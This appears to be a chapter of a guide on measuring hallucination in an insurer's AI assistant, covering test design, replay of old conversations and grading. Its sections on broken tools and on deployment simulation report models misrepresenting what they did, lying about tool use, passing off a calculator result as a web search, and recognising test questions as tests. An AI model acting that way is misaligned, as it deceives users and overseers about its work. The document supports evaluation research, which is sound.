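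Part of the dispute is about what counts as a hallucination. One Thomson Reuters executive seemed to use the word only for invented cases, statutes and regulations. By that definition, many of the errors the study found would not count, including a Westlaw answer that stated the opposite of what the Supreme Court held in *Robers v. United States*. A lawyer who relied on that answer would still get the law wrong, even though the case is real.

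The tests also date back to spring 2024, and LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises reading the study with caution because it seems to describe earlier versions of the products. The study's rates should not be quoted for today's Lexis or Westlaw. The more general finding, that document search reduces hallucinations without eliminating them, has held up better. The GPT-5 systems in the GDPR test by Das and colleagues also searched documents and still made unsupported or contradicted claims.

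### Output tests and component tests

An organisation can learn much more about its own product than outside researchers can, because it can examine the product's components. Version 1.0 of Singapore's Starter Kit, which IMDA published in January 2026, explains how to test an application before launch. It covers five risks: hallucination and inaccuracy, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leakage and prompts designed to defeat the safeguards. For each relevant risk, the organisation sets a pass mark, tests the finished application and then its components, and analyses the failures.

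Output testing treats the application as a black box. Testers send questions to the application with every filter and safeguard in place, then judge the outputs.

For questions within the application's domain, testers compare each answer with an expected answer written in advance. If there is no expected answer, for example because a company's policies change often, they check whether a reference document supports each claim in the answer. IMDA calls this grounding.

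Questions outside the domain should get a refusal or a standard fallback message. The most useful test questions fall just outside it. IMDA suggests asking a flight-booking app to book a hotel or to cancel somebody else's ticket. The insurer could ask its assistant about a rival's plan, or whether a lump in the neck needs a scan.

Testers use component testing to find the causes of errors. They can run one part by itself, or run the whole system with and without that part and compare the results. IMDA recommends component testing even when the outputs look good, because a system can retrieve irrelevant documents and still produce the right answer. The model may have learned that answer in training, and the system may fail on questions that the training didn't cover.

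For document search, IMDA compares the system to a student in an open-book exam. A student who gets a question wrong either opened the wrong chapter or misread the right one. To test whether the system opened the right chapter, testers list the passages it should have found and calculate two figures:

- **Retrieval precision** is the share of retrieved passages that are on the list.
- **Retrieval recall** is the share of passages on the list that the search retrieved.

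Suppose answering a question about an MRI requires two passages, one on coverage and one on approval. The search returns five passages, including the one on coverage but not the one on approval. Precision is one in five, or 20%, and recall is one in two, or 50%. The model can't warn the member about approval unless it guesses.

IMDA suggests putting recall first, since models tend to be good at ignoring irrelevant text. If recall is high and the answers are still wrong, too much irrelevant text may be the problem. Magesh and colleagues are more concerned about irrelevant text, and cite research in which distracting documents made answers worse. The insurer should probably measure both recall and how much irrelevant text is retrieved, because its plans are similar enough that a passage from the wrong plan is easy to mistake for one from the right plan.

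Similar documents also make it harder to list the passages the search should find. A common shortcut is to generate each test question from a passage and treat that passage as the only correct result. But if the search returns another passage that answers the question equally well, the test will count it as a failure.

To test whether the model misread the chapter, testers check each claim in the answer against the text the search returned. An answer can score high on this test even if the documents are wrong, as with the outdated copayment.

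IMDA sets no universal pass mark, because a medical diagnosis app needs more accuracy than a general enquiry app. Each organisation chooses its own mark before testing, so that it can't adjust the mark to suit the results, and documents the reasons for any later change. Even a 99% score may not be good enough if the other 1% of answers are dangerous. Letting organisations set their own marks is sensible, but a vendor's claim that a product "passed the Starter Kit tests" means little unless the vendor also gives the pass mark and the test questions.

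### Lessons from the assurance pilot

Much of this advice came from practice. In AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Pilot* (2025), IMDA and its non-profit subsidiary matched 17 organisations that had deployed AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. The testers rarely used off-the-shelf benchmarks except to check for unsafe content. Thirteen of the 17 project teams had trouble finding or generating suitable test data, and four could not see enough of what happened inside the application. Most projects used only a few hundred test cases, and many took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks, which a health insurer could easily manage.

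Changi General Hospital provided the clearest example of component testing. Its application summarises medical reports and recommends how to monitor the patient under a standard guideline. Testers first compared only the final output with an expert's version. The testing firm Softserve then added two checks. One compared the facts that the model had extracted from the reports with an expert's list. The other used ordinary code to run those facts through the guideline's decision tree and find the recommendation they should lead to. If the facts are right but the model's recommendation differs from the tree's, the model has misapplied the guideline, while wrong facts mean that the error occurred during or before extraction.

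The pilot also found that standard measures can hide important errors. A summary score might weight every fact equally, even though a wrong polyp count in a colonoscopy report could make the whole summary useless.

To have a 99.99% chance of seeing at least one failure that occurs 0.01% of the time, a tester needs about 92,000 random prompts. A guest article in the pilot's report puts the number at about 10,000, and the Starter Kit repeats that figure, but 10,000 prompts give only about a 63% chance (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰). For the insurer, a 0.01% failure rate would mean five bad answers a month. It is unlikely to find them by asking more random questions and would do better to look for the conditions that produce them.

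The pilot can't show whether any of the applications hallucinated less than what they replaced, because IMDA and the foundation studied only how the participants chose and ran their tests and did not ask for the results.

### Breaking a part on purpose

Testers can find those conditions by creating them. The insurer's record lookup will eventually time out, and a test in which every tool works won't show what the assistant tells the member when that happens.

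OpenAI ran tests of this kind for the GPT-5 system card. In one, it gave models tasks that required web browsing, then disabled the browsing tools or made them return error codes. In another, it asked models questions about images but removed the images. It counted the responses that misrepresented what the model had done or how it had reached its answer, such as by describing a chart that wasn't there.

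| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Broken browsing tools: misleading answers | 61% | 11% |
| Missing images: misleading answers | 87% | 9% |
| Unanswerable or unclear questions: share correctly declined | 44% | 53% |

OpenAI calls the misleading answers deception, but they count as hallucinations here.

The first two improvements are large, but OpenAI had trained gpt-5-thinking on very similar situations, disabling tools and removing content from requests, then rewarding the model for admitting that it could not do the task. The gain was much smaller in the third row, which comes from AbstentionBench, a benchmark that OpenAI did not design. The model may have become better at recognising certain kinds of breakage than at recognising when it lacks an answer. The insurer's system could fail in quite different ways. A search might return an empty list with no error code, or a lookup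 might return the record of another member with the same name.

Behaviour under failure can also change sharply between models. OpenAI's September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra reports a tenfold difference from its predecessor when search is unavailable. An insurer that changes models should therefore repeat these tests, even if the rest of the system stays the same.

The expected number of errors also depends on how often the part fails. Suppose a lookup fails in one request in a hundred, or 500 of the insurer's 50,000 requests a month. An assistant that misleads the member in 61% of those cases would give 305 bad answers a month, and one that does so in 11% would give 55.

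Removing a document is as informative as disabling a tool. KnowOrNot, a free program from Singapore's government technology agency, generates questions and answers from an organisation's documents, then removes pieces of information one at a time and checks whether the model still answers. The insurer could delete the section on MRI approval from a test copy of the plan and ask the assistant whether an MRI needs approval. If the assistant confidently gives a rule, it is relying on its training or guessing. Even if the rule is right, its earlier correct answers to this question did not prove that it reads the plan.

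### Tracing an error to its cause

If the assistant again quotes the old $20 copayment instead of $40, the log of what the system retrieved and did, together with the documents, should show where the error began.

| What the log and documents show | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|
| The document store has only last year's plan, or the current plan contains a misprint | Source document |
| The store has the current plan, but the search did not return the right passage | Retrieval |
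| The search returned the passage that gives $40, and the model wrote $20 | Generation |
| The model wrote $40, and a later step changed it | Output filter or other processing |

The tester can easily check the diagnosis by giving the model the correct passage by hand and asking the question again several times, since one answer might be right by luck. If the answer becomes $40, retrieval or the source was at fault. If the model keeps writing $20, the problem is in generation, and improving the search won't help.

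An error can have more than one cause. In the Wilgarten answer, the search returned an irrelevant case, and the model then misreported who had decided it. In another example from Magesh and colleagues, Lexis+ AI gave the "undue burden" test for abortion restrictions, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. It cited a real case that nobody had overturned but that described the old test. An automatic check against the cited text might well have passed this answer.

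Tracing also helps the insurer identify what caused an improvement. If version B makes fewer errors because outdated plans were removed from its document store, version A would probably improve just as much from the same change. Running A with B's documents would show whether it does, and might save the insurer the cost of a new model.

### What to fix and what to record

A test result applies to the configuration that produced it. After several countries ran a joint testing exercise, the US standards agency NIST listed small differences that may alter results, including the model version, how testers implemented the benchmark, and quantization, which means storing a model's numbers less precisely so that it costs less to run. If an insurer tests the full model but deploys a quantized copy, the test results are for a different system from the one in use.

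Before the final tests, the insurer should freeze version B and record:

- the exact model version, its settings and any quantization;
- the full instructions;
- a dated copy of the plan documents, and how the system divides and searches them;
- the tools, and what each one can access;
- the routing rules, including any fallback models;
- the filters and the rules for declining or passing a question to staff.

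IMDA and AI Verify Foundation expect participants in their *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), the successor to the pilot, to publish some of these details, including the architecture, the model and the data source, along with their test methods and thresholds. The results stay confidential. The insurer should also keep the answer, the retrieved passages and the tool calls for each test case, as Chatrath and colleagues do, because nobody can trace an error later without them.

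Some parts of the system will change after testing. OpenAI said it trained GPT-5's router continuously on users' behaviour, and the insurer's plans change every January. IMDA recommends repeating the same tests after a significant change to the model, instructions, architecture or connected systems, and running a smaller set at scheduled reviews. If the insurer tests version B in October and launches it in January with new plan documents, it should update the expected answers and run the tests again before launch.

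## Choosing test cases that represent real use

An insurer can get a misleading hallucination rate if its test questions differ from the ones members ask, even when it freezes version B and copies every document and tool.

### Where test cases come from

| Source | Question it can answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of past requests | How often will the system hallucinate in ordinary use? | Contains few rare cases |
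| Cases that experts write | Can the system handle the situations experts worry about? | Experts may not know how often each situation arises |
| Synthetic cases, which a language model writes | Does the system cope with every topic in the documents? | The questions tend to borrow the documents' wording |
| Adversarial cases, designed to cause failures | How can the system fail, and how badly? | The failure rate depends on how hard the testers tried |
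| Cases that users complained about | Has the organisation fixed known faults? | Leaves out errors that nobody noticed |

Only the random sample directly measures how often the system hallucinates in use, and it is easy to bias. If the insurer samples only the questions that version A answered, it leaves out the ones A declined or passed to staff, which are probably harder. Removing duplicates also distorts the sample. If 3,000 members a month ask about MRI scans, those questions should appear in the test far more often than a question only one member asked.

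Synthetic questions are easy to produce and can cover every section of a plan, but their wording is often too tidy. A language model given the section on durable medical equipment might generate "Does the plan cover durable medical equipment?" A member is more likely to type "will u pay for my moms walker", which shares no important word with the section and is harder for the search to match.

### Weighting the cases

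Suppose 90% of the insurer's requests are routine and the assistant gets 2% of those wrong, while the other 10% are unusual and it gets 20% of those wrong. The error rate in use is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20%, or 3.8%. A test set split evenly between routine and unusual requests would show an error rate of 11% for the same system, almost three times as high.

Testers can correct for this by reweighting the results, which means multiplying the error rate for each kind of request by that kind's share of real requests and adding up the products. This turns the 11% back into 3.8%. Reweighting also lets testers include extra unusual cases on purpose. A random sample of 500 requests would contain about 50 unusual ones, while an even split contains 250 and so gives a much more precise estimate of their error rate.

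The mix of requests can also change which version looks better. Suppose version A has the error rates above, and version B gets 4% of routine requests and 10% of unusual ones wrong. On the evenly split test, B's error rate is 7% and A's is 11%, so B appears to make 36% fewer errors. In use, however, B's error rate is 4.6% and A's is 3.8%. If the insurer switched to B because of the test, it would send out 2,300 flawed answers a month instead of 1,900.

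Reweighting requires a record of each test case's request type and a fair estimate of how common each type is in real use. For example, if unusual requests made up 20% of the total instead of 10%, A's rate would be 5.6%. Reweighting also can't correct for differences that nobody recorded. If the "routine" test cases are all about checkups but real members also ask about ambulance bills, reweighting can't make the results account for the ambulance questions.

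### Replaying old conversations through a new model

OpenAI has tried random sampling on a very large scale, with a method it calls Deployment Simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how it works:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
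2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Fix the grading instructions for each known kind of misbehaviour, and count how many replies the grader flags. That share is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

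The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of the other three. They removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded business accounts, conversations with file attachments, and traffic from products that other companies build on the models, so the sample doesn't include the insurer's kind of use.

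The graders looked for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as hate or help with self-harm. The other nine include lying about tools and claiming to have finished work that the model had not done.

The team registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the results, though not all of them before the model's release. It registered a first set publicly on 6 March 2026, improved the replay method after the release, and registered new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes, which covered the second and third weeks after release, until 21 April. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

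The insurer could replay a few thousand of version A's old questions through version B in the same way. In a long conversation, though, A's earlier replies stay in place, so if A wrongly told a member that a scan needs no approval, B has to continue from that mistake. Replay also covers only the next reply, so it doesn't show how the member would have responded to B. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates.

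Tools are harder to reproduce, because a record lookup has to return the member's record as it stood on the day of the question, and B must not be able to change anything. Williams and colleagues faced this problem with about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to AI agents. They used another language model to simulate the tools' responses, then tested whether a judging model could tell real runs from simulated ones. At first the judge mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, once the simulating model had the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

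Replay has another advantage over written tests, which models often recognise as tests. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, but at least 98.9% of the items in every group of traditional tests. It seems to have relied mostly on format, such as exam-style questions. A model might take more care over facts when it recognises a test, although the study didn't measure that.

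### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7 in 100,000.

Williams and colleagues compared replay with the hard prompts that OpenAI normally uses in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. The hard prompts are real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. In 13 cases, the rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release. Replay had predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%), and the hard prompts in 7 (54%).

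Thirteen cases is a small sample, and nine of them come from the retrospective forecasts. Three of the hard prompts' six misses were ties on extremism, where every model's failure rate was zero. A test that every model passes can't show a change, so a tie is a shortcoming, but a less serious one than predicting the wrong direction. Excluding those three cases, replay was right in nine of ten and the hard prompts in seven of ten.

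A tougher baseline is to assume that each rate for GPT-5.4 will equal the rate for GPT-5.2. Replay came closer to the actual rates in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, and the team's main hypothesis, that replay would beat this baseline, failed. Replay did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9.

OpenAI reasonably argues that the categories with large changes are the most important to get right, but nobody knows before release which categories those will be. An insurer with a forecast that B will hallucinate half as often can't tell whether the actual change will be large, in which case replay predicts well, or small, in which case assuming no change predicts better.

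Replay's worst forecast was too low by a factor of 21. It was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator and presents the result as a web search. Replay forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Replay did better when the behaviour first appeared, with GPT-5.1, because its automatic search for new misbehaviour would have found it before that model's release.

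To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. Because the model and the requests were the same, any systematic difference from the real rates had to come from the replay set-up. The set-up caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect set-up, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

The insurer should copy this check by replaying A's old questions through A before testing B. If A hallucinates in 4% of its live answers but only 2% of its replayed ones, something in the test differs from the live system, and B's replayed rate is unreliable too. For this reason, OpenAI now compares a replay of the new model with a replay of the old one, so that faults in the set-up partly cancel out (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026).

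Requests also change over time. Rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week while a single model was in use than between one model and the next, though OpenAI was also changing the models' instructions during those weeks. Williams and colleagues suggest that sampling only the most recent conversations might have worked better than sampling from the long periods they used. The insurer's members presumably ask more about new deductibles in January than in October, so a test before a January launch should include questions from the previous January, with answers updated to the new plans.

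Even a very large replay will miss rare errors. OpenAI says its experiments could not be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If the insurer replayed a whole month's 50,000 questions, it would have only about a 22% chance of seeing an error that occurs once in 200,000.

### What the forecasts cover about false statements

The 92% figure covers only harmful content, not hallucination, because OpenAI had no comparable hard prompts for the other categories. The study's appendix lists seven categories that concern false or overconfident statements, and the table gives their rates per 100,000 replies.

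| Category | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256 | 281 | 259 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244 | 339 | 247 |
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 49 | 15 | 35 |
| Claiming to work in the background | 16 | 12 | 8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 2 | 35 |

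Replay predicted the new rate of lying about tools to within 5%, even though that rate had more than tripled. But in five of the seven categories, assuming no change would have been more accurate than the replay forecast. The forecast for fabricated facts was especially poor. Replay predicted that the rate would fall by more than half, but it rose by a fifth.

"Fabricated facts" is also much narrower than it sounds. The grader flags a reply only if the model presents something as true after indicating in its private reasoning that it is not. It doesn't flag a wrong deductible given by mistake. Aigazine, a news site, reports that OpenAI found a major factual error in 5.8% of GPT-5.2's responses to prompts that resembled real conversations. That rate, 5,800 in 100,000, is over 20 times the same model's rate of fabricated facts, though the graders and samples were different.

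The measurements in this category are also somewhat unreliable. The team first registered GPT-5.2's rate as 74 instead of 268, a copying error that had made replay look better, and corrected it after seeing the results. When replay showed an increase in fabricated facts for GPT-5.5, OpenAI suspected that removing identifying details from conversations had produced false alarms. The insurer could have a similar problem if it deletes the plan's name from a question to protect a member's privacy, because a question that had one right answer may then be impossible to answer.

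OpenAI has continued to use the method, but it could not fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts after the model's release because it had changed the replay set-up too much since making them. An insurer that wants to learn from its own forecasts should keep the old set-up running until it has checked them.

The study therefore does not show whether replay can predict how often a system makes ordinary factual errors. The method does not rule this out, but the insurer would need a grader that checks each answer against the plan documents, the member's record and the action log.

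### Replaying public conversations

Outside auditors can't see OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried the method on WildChat, a public collection. Its makers gathered the conversations in 2023 and 2024 by giving people free access to ChatGPT if they agreed to let the transcripts be published. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations through each of three newer models.

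The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. They were right about which of two models was better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is weak evidence about any particular model, but it's useful to an auditor who has no other evidence.

Auditors usually can't read a model's private reasoning. Without that reasoning, the average error on categories other than harmful content rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance.

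WildChat itself would be of little use to an insurer, since few of those users can have been asking about their deductibles.

### Tests built from users' complaints

OpenAI moved its main hallucination tests away from representative conversations while it was developing replay for other kinds of misbehaviour. It tested GPT-5 in August 2025 on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, and apparently did much the same for GPT-5.2. By GPT-5.4 in March 2026, its headline figures came from conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. On these, the new model's claims were 33% less likely to be false and its full responses 18% less likely to contain an error, according to the announcement quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.4 doubles down on safety as competition heats up*. The gains for GPT-5.5 mentioned earlier, 23% per claim and 3% per response, also come from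 flagged conversations.

OpenAI chose especially error-prone cases for its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and says their error rates "should not be interpreted as hallucination rates observed in production".

Anyone who sees only the launch announcement may miss that warning. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found that the hallucination rate in the announcement for GPT-6 Astra changed from 4.2% to 2% and back in little more than a day. The rate for its predecessor went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. The original figures imply that the new model cut the rate by 66%, and the temporary figures imply a cut of 79%. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact model version, set-up and run, and that it had made fixes to give its best estimates. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, noted that the system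 card doesn't give the number of test items. Without that number, outsiders can't judge how much of the change was noise.

The reductions of 52.5% and 37.3% reported in OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), also come from selected prompts, high-stakes ones for the first figure and flagged conversations for the second. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes a third set, of prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations that involve many facts. OpenAI calls this its primary set, and it is probably the closest of the three to ordinary use, but the announcement gives no figure for it. OpenAI says none of the three sets reflects how often errors occur in production.

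The choice of set can greatly affect how much a model appears to improve. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports results on the same three sets for the company's August 2026 updates. The smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, made over 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on high-stakes prompts, but only about 30% fewer on each of the other two sets. The larger GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer on all three. A buyer who saw only the high-stakes result would think the two models had improved about equally.

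#### How the selection favours the new version

A test set made from one system's failures is biased against that system. Suppose the insurer asks versions A and B the same 1,000 questions, and each gets 100 wrong, including 40 that both get wrong. A test set made from A's failures would contain 100 questions that A got wrong but only 40 that B got wrong, even though both versions made the same number of errors on the original 1,000.

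| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 840 | 60 | 900 |
| A wrong | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

If systems A and B both have an error rate of 10%, a test set made up of the 100 questions that A got wrong will still make B look 60% better, because A fails all 100 and B fails 40. Using the questions that B got wrong would make A look 60% better.

A test built from A's failures leaves out the 900 questions that A got right, including the 60 where B makes a new mistake. The insurer can find B's true error rate only by testing those questions too. B fails 40% of the questions that A got wrong and 6.7% of the ones it got right, so B's overall error rate is again 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 6.7% = 10%.

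Chance adds to the bias, because a system that answers a question wrongly today may answer it correctly tomorrow. Even A would probably do better on a test made from its own failures. The insurer should run A again on the complaints instead of assuming that it fails them all. If A now fails 70 of the 100 questions and B fails 40, B's apparent reduction in errors shrinks from 60% to 43%. That figure is still too high, because the set leaves out questions that A answered correctly but B gets wrong.

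It is unclear how much this affects OpenAI's figures, because its flagged conversations come from users of "prior models" and it doesn't say how many involved the baseline model. If all the complaints were about an older model, the baseline would be at less of a disadvantage. GPT-5.5's gain per response was also only 3%, so using a flagged set doesn't guarantee a flattering result. OpenAI's other measure, whether a model repeats the specific error the user flagged, is more exposed to the bias because a different model may well make a different mistake.

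Complaints are also a poor guide to which errors matter, because people can report only the errors they notice. A member who receives the wrong phone number will soon find out, but one who is wrongly told that a treatment isn't covered may go without it and never complain.

#### What complaint sets are good for

Complaint sets are an efficient way to find and fix known faults. If 2% of answers contain a hallucination, someone who reads 500 random answers will find about ten. The same reader could take 500 complaints, discard the mistaken ones, and still have hundreds of errors to study, which is a much better way to learn why the search keeps finding last year's plan. OpenAI gives a similar reason for its difficult prompts, which it uses as a sensitive signal for research over time.

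The insurer should therefore use complaints to guide repairs and to check that old faults haven't returned. It should withhold some complaints from the product team, since a team can fix the questions it has seen without fixing the underlying fault. But it should estimate the hallucination rate from a random sample of requests, or from a deliberately uneven sample that it has reweighted.

### Starting without past requests

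An organisation launching its first assistant has no old conversations to replay. Most teams in Singapore's assurance pilot had similar trouble, but most organisations have other records of what people ask. An insurer with no assistant yet would still have phone transcripts, emails and letters from members. These contain real questions, although people who phone may have harder problems than people who use chat, and they explain their problems differently.

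Before anyone writes a question, experts can fill the gaps with a sampling plan that sets how many cases of each kind the test will include. They might divide questions by topic and by the member's plan type and circumstances, then use call and claims records to estimate how common each kind will be. Front-line staff should write many of the questions, because they know how members talk. Some questions should be vague, misspelled or based on a false assumption.

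Suppose the second insurer writes 100 questions on each of four topics and gets these results.

| Topic | Expected share of requests | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Costs | 40% | 3% |
| Coverage | 35% | 2% |
| Approval | 15% | 12% |
| Everything else | 10% | 6% |

The reweighted rate is 4.3%, but the shares are guesses, so the insurer should check how the rate changes if they are wrong. If approval questions turn out to be 30% of requests and the other topics shrink in proportion, the rate is 5.7%. Reporting both figures is more honest than reporting 4.3% alone, and it shows that the insurer most needs to find out how often members will ask about approval.

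A silent trial tests the assistant on real questions instead of guesses about what members will ask. The assistant drafts a reply to each new request while staff answer as usual. Members never see the drafts, so a bad one cannot harm them, and the staff's answers provide a baseline. Graders should check both the drafts and the staff's answers against the plan documents, because staff make mistakes too. The assistant's tools should be read-only, and the trial should last long enough to include busy periods such as the start of a plan year.

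The trial can't show how a conversation with the assistant would develop after the first reply, because the member responds to what the employee wrote and the assistant drafts its next reply from there. Members may also write differently when they know they are talking to a machine. Because nobody reads the drafts, the trial also can't show whether members would notice an error or act on it.

To see how the assistant performs in real use, the insurer needs a limited pilot in which the assistant answers a small group of members. Staff can read every reply before it goes out, or soon afterwards if a delay would spoil the test. The insurer should record the assistant's original drafts, because corrected replies would hide its errors. It should also choose members at random where it can, since volunteers may be more comfortable with technology and ask easier questions. The pilot provides evidence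 for the decision to launch, unlike a staged release, which follows approval.

Live tests and difficult offline tests can give different results. In simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1% of replies from the August version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol met the company's safety policy, down from 96.7% for its predecessor. OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies about self-harm during live experiments and said it would investigate the difference. The simulated conversations may have exaggerated the problem, or bad replies may have been too rare for the live experiments to detect.

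A small pilot could also easily miss rare errors, so the insurer still needs to look for dangerous ones using adversarial cases and deliberate failures.

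## Deciding whether an output is wrong: human reviewers and AI graders

After version B answers the test questions, a human reviewer or an AI grader has to decide which answers are wrong. Graders make mistakes, and one that misses half the errors will roughly halve the measured hallucination rate.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

Suppose version B tells a member that the plan covers outpatient MRI scans, that it has checked the member's record, that the member will pay $40, and that the scan needs no approval. The usual way to check such an answer is to split it into claims, search for evidence on each one, label each claim, and combine the labels into a verdict, as *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes.

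| Claim | Where to look | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The plan covers outpatient MRI scans | Plan document in force | Supported |
| The assistant checked the member's record | Action log | Supported |
| The member will pay $40 | Plan document and member's record | Supported |
| The scan needs no approval | Approval rules in the plan | Contradicted |

One claim in four is wrong, so the answer counts as flawed.

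Language models often split the answer into claims, and they make mistakes. *ElementCheck* (2026) gives the example of the "claim" "Retrieval-based indexing", which nobody could label true or false. Splitting can also remove a condition. "You pay $40 if the clinic is in our network" may become "You pay $40", which is false for other clinics. As *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) points out, a mistake in splitting or labelling carries through to the final verdict. It helps to show the grader the whole answer beside each claim, as OpenAI did when it used o3 to check long answers.

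The insurer should test the checking procedure before relying on it. *ElementCheck* provides 5,020 sentences from 380 model answers, with human-verified labels, for this purpose. An easier test is to plant errors in correct answers, such as changing $40 to $20, and count how many the procedure catches. Real errors may be harder to spot than planted ones, so this count may overstate how well the procedure works.

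When reviewers disagree, a majority vote is a poor way to decide who is right. If one reviewer finds the approval rule and two overlook it, the correct reviewer is outvoted. It is better to treat every flag as a possible error and have an adjudicator decide from the evidence. The adjudicator should record a verdict before reading the reviewers' comments, because a persuasive comment can be wrong.

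### Experts, lay reviewers and language models

| Grader | Cost | Main blind spots | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Highest | Small errors in mostly correct text; reliance on memory | Experts disagree on borderline cases |
| Lay reviewer | Lower | Technical errors; confident or polished wording | Depends on training and instructions |
| Language model | Lowest | Errors it would make itself; anything it has no evidence for | Can change a lot with its instructions |

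If an expert needs 15 minutes to grade each answer, 5,000 answers take 1,250 hours. A language model can grade them overnight, so most large evaluations use one.

Hiring human reviewers doesn't guarantee that they'll find the errors. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman had medical professionals, medical students and AI researchers review chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infections, section by section, and had GPT-5 review the same answers. Medical experts and professional fact-checkers then adjudicated 834 sections, nearly all of which the reviewers had disagreed about, either with each other or with GPT-5. Against the adjudicated labels, a single human reviewer caught about 20% of the errors. GPT-5 caught 71% by the medical experts' labels and 80% by the fact-checkers', and about 90% of its flags were right. The medical experts marked a major error in 35% of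 their initial judgments.

The design favours GPT-5 somewhat. Of the 834 sections, 389 went to the adjudicators only because GPT-5 had flagged them, and the adjudicators also read its comments before their final verdict. If GPT-5 and all the reviewers missed an error, the section usually counted as correct. In new runs whose flags had not gone to adjudication, GPT-5 did worse but still caught far more errors than a single reviewer. The gap between GPT-5 and the reviewers is therefore probably real, but the 71% and 80% figures are too favourable to GPT-5.

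People can miss errors in well-written text. When language models drafted judgments for a Polish legal exam, the examiners praised the style, but the drafts cited statutes that don't exist. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) warns that such text gives non-experts a false sense of legal correctness.

Language model graders may be open to the same influence. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) tests this by pairing plain, correct answers with false ones in impressive wording, such as "It is an indisputable fact that hair and nails grow posthumously." Other false answers cite an invented paper or use professional formatting. The insurer could write similar pairs about deductibles and see which answers its grader prefers.

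Access to evidence helps graders a great deal. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) gave graders pairs of long factual answers and asked which was better. With a simple prompt, GPT-4o matched the reference labels 63% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Adding a fact-checking tool raised this to 81%, higher than the human annotators' rate. But a better prompt without the tool reached 78%, so the instructions deserve as much care as the tools.

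### Why raw agreement misleads

People usually validate a grader by reporting how often it agrees with human reviewers. When errors are rare, even a useless grader can have a high agreement rate. If 4% of answers are flawed, a grader that passes every answer will agree with a perfect reviewer 96% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two graders would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

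Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha works similarly and allows for more than two graders. In Cecil and Freedman's study, pairs of first-pass reviewers agreed on 84.5% of labels. But reviewers flagged only about 10% of sections as wrong, and two people flagging sections at random at that rate would agree 81.8% of the time. Kappa is then (0.845 − 0.818) / (1 − 0.818), or about 0.15, the same as the alpha that the study reports. Of the sections flagged by at least one reviewer in a pair, only 13% were flagged by both.

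Kappa and alpha can make agreement look too low when almost all outputs deserve the same verdict. Pairs of medical experts agreed on 81% of the adjudicated sections, but their alpha was only 0.05, because almost all of those sections contained errors and there were few sound ones to agree on. It is therefore best to publish the full table of verdicts, as *Beyond Case Law* (2026) does for a language model that graded GPT-4o's answers to legal questions.

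| | People: correct | People: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grader: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Grader: wrong | 10.8% | 27.1% |

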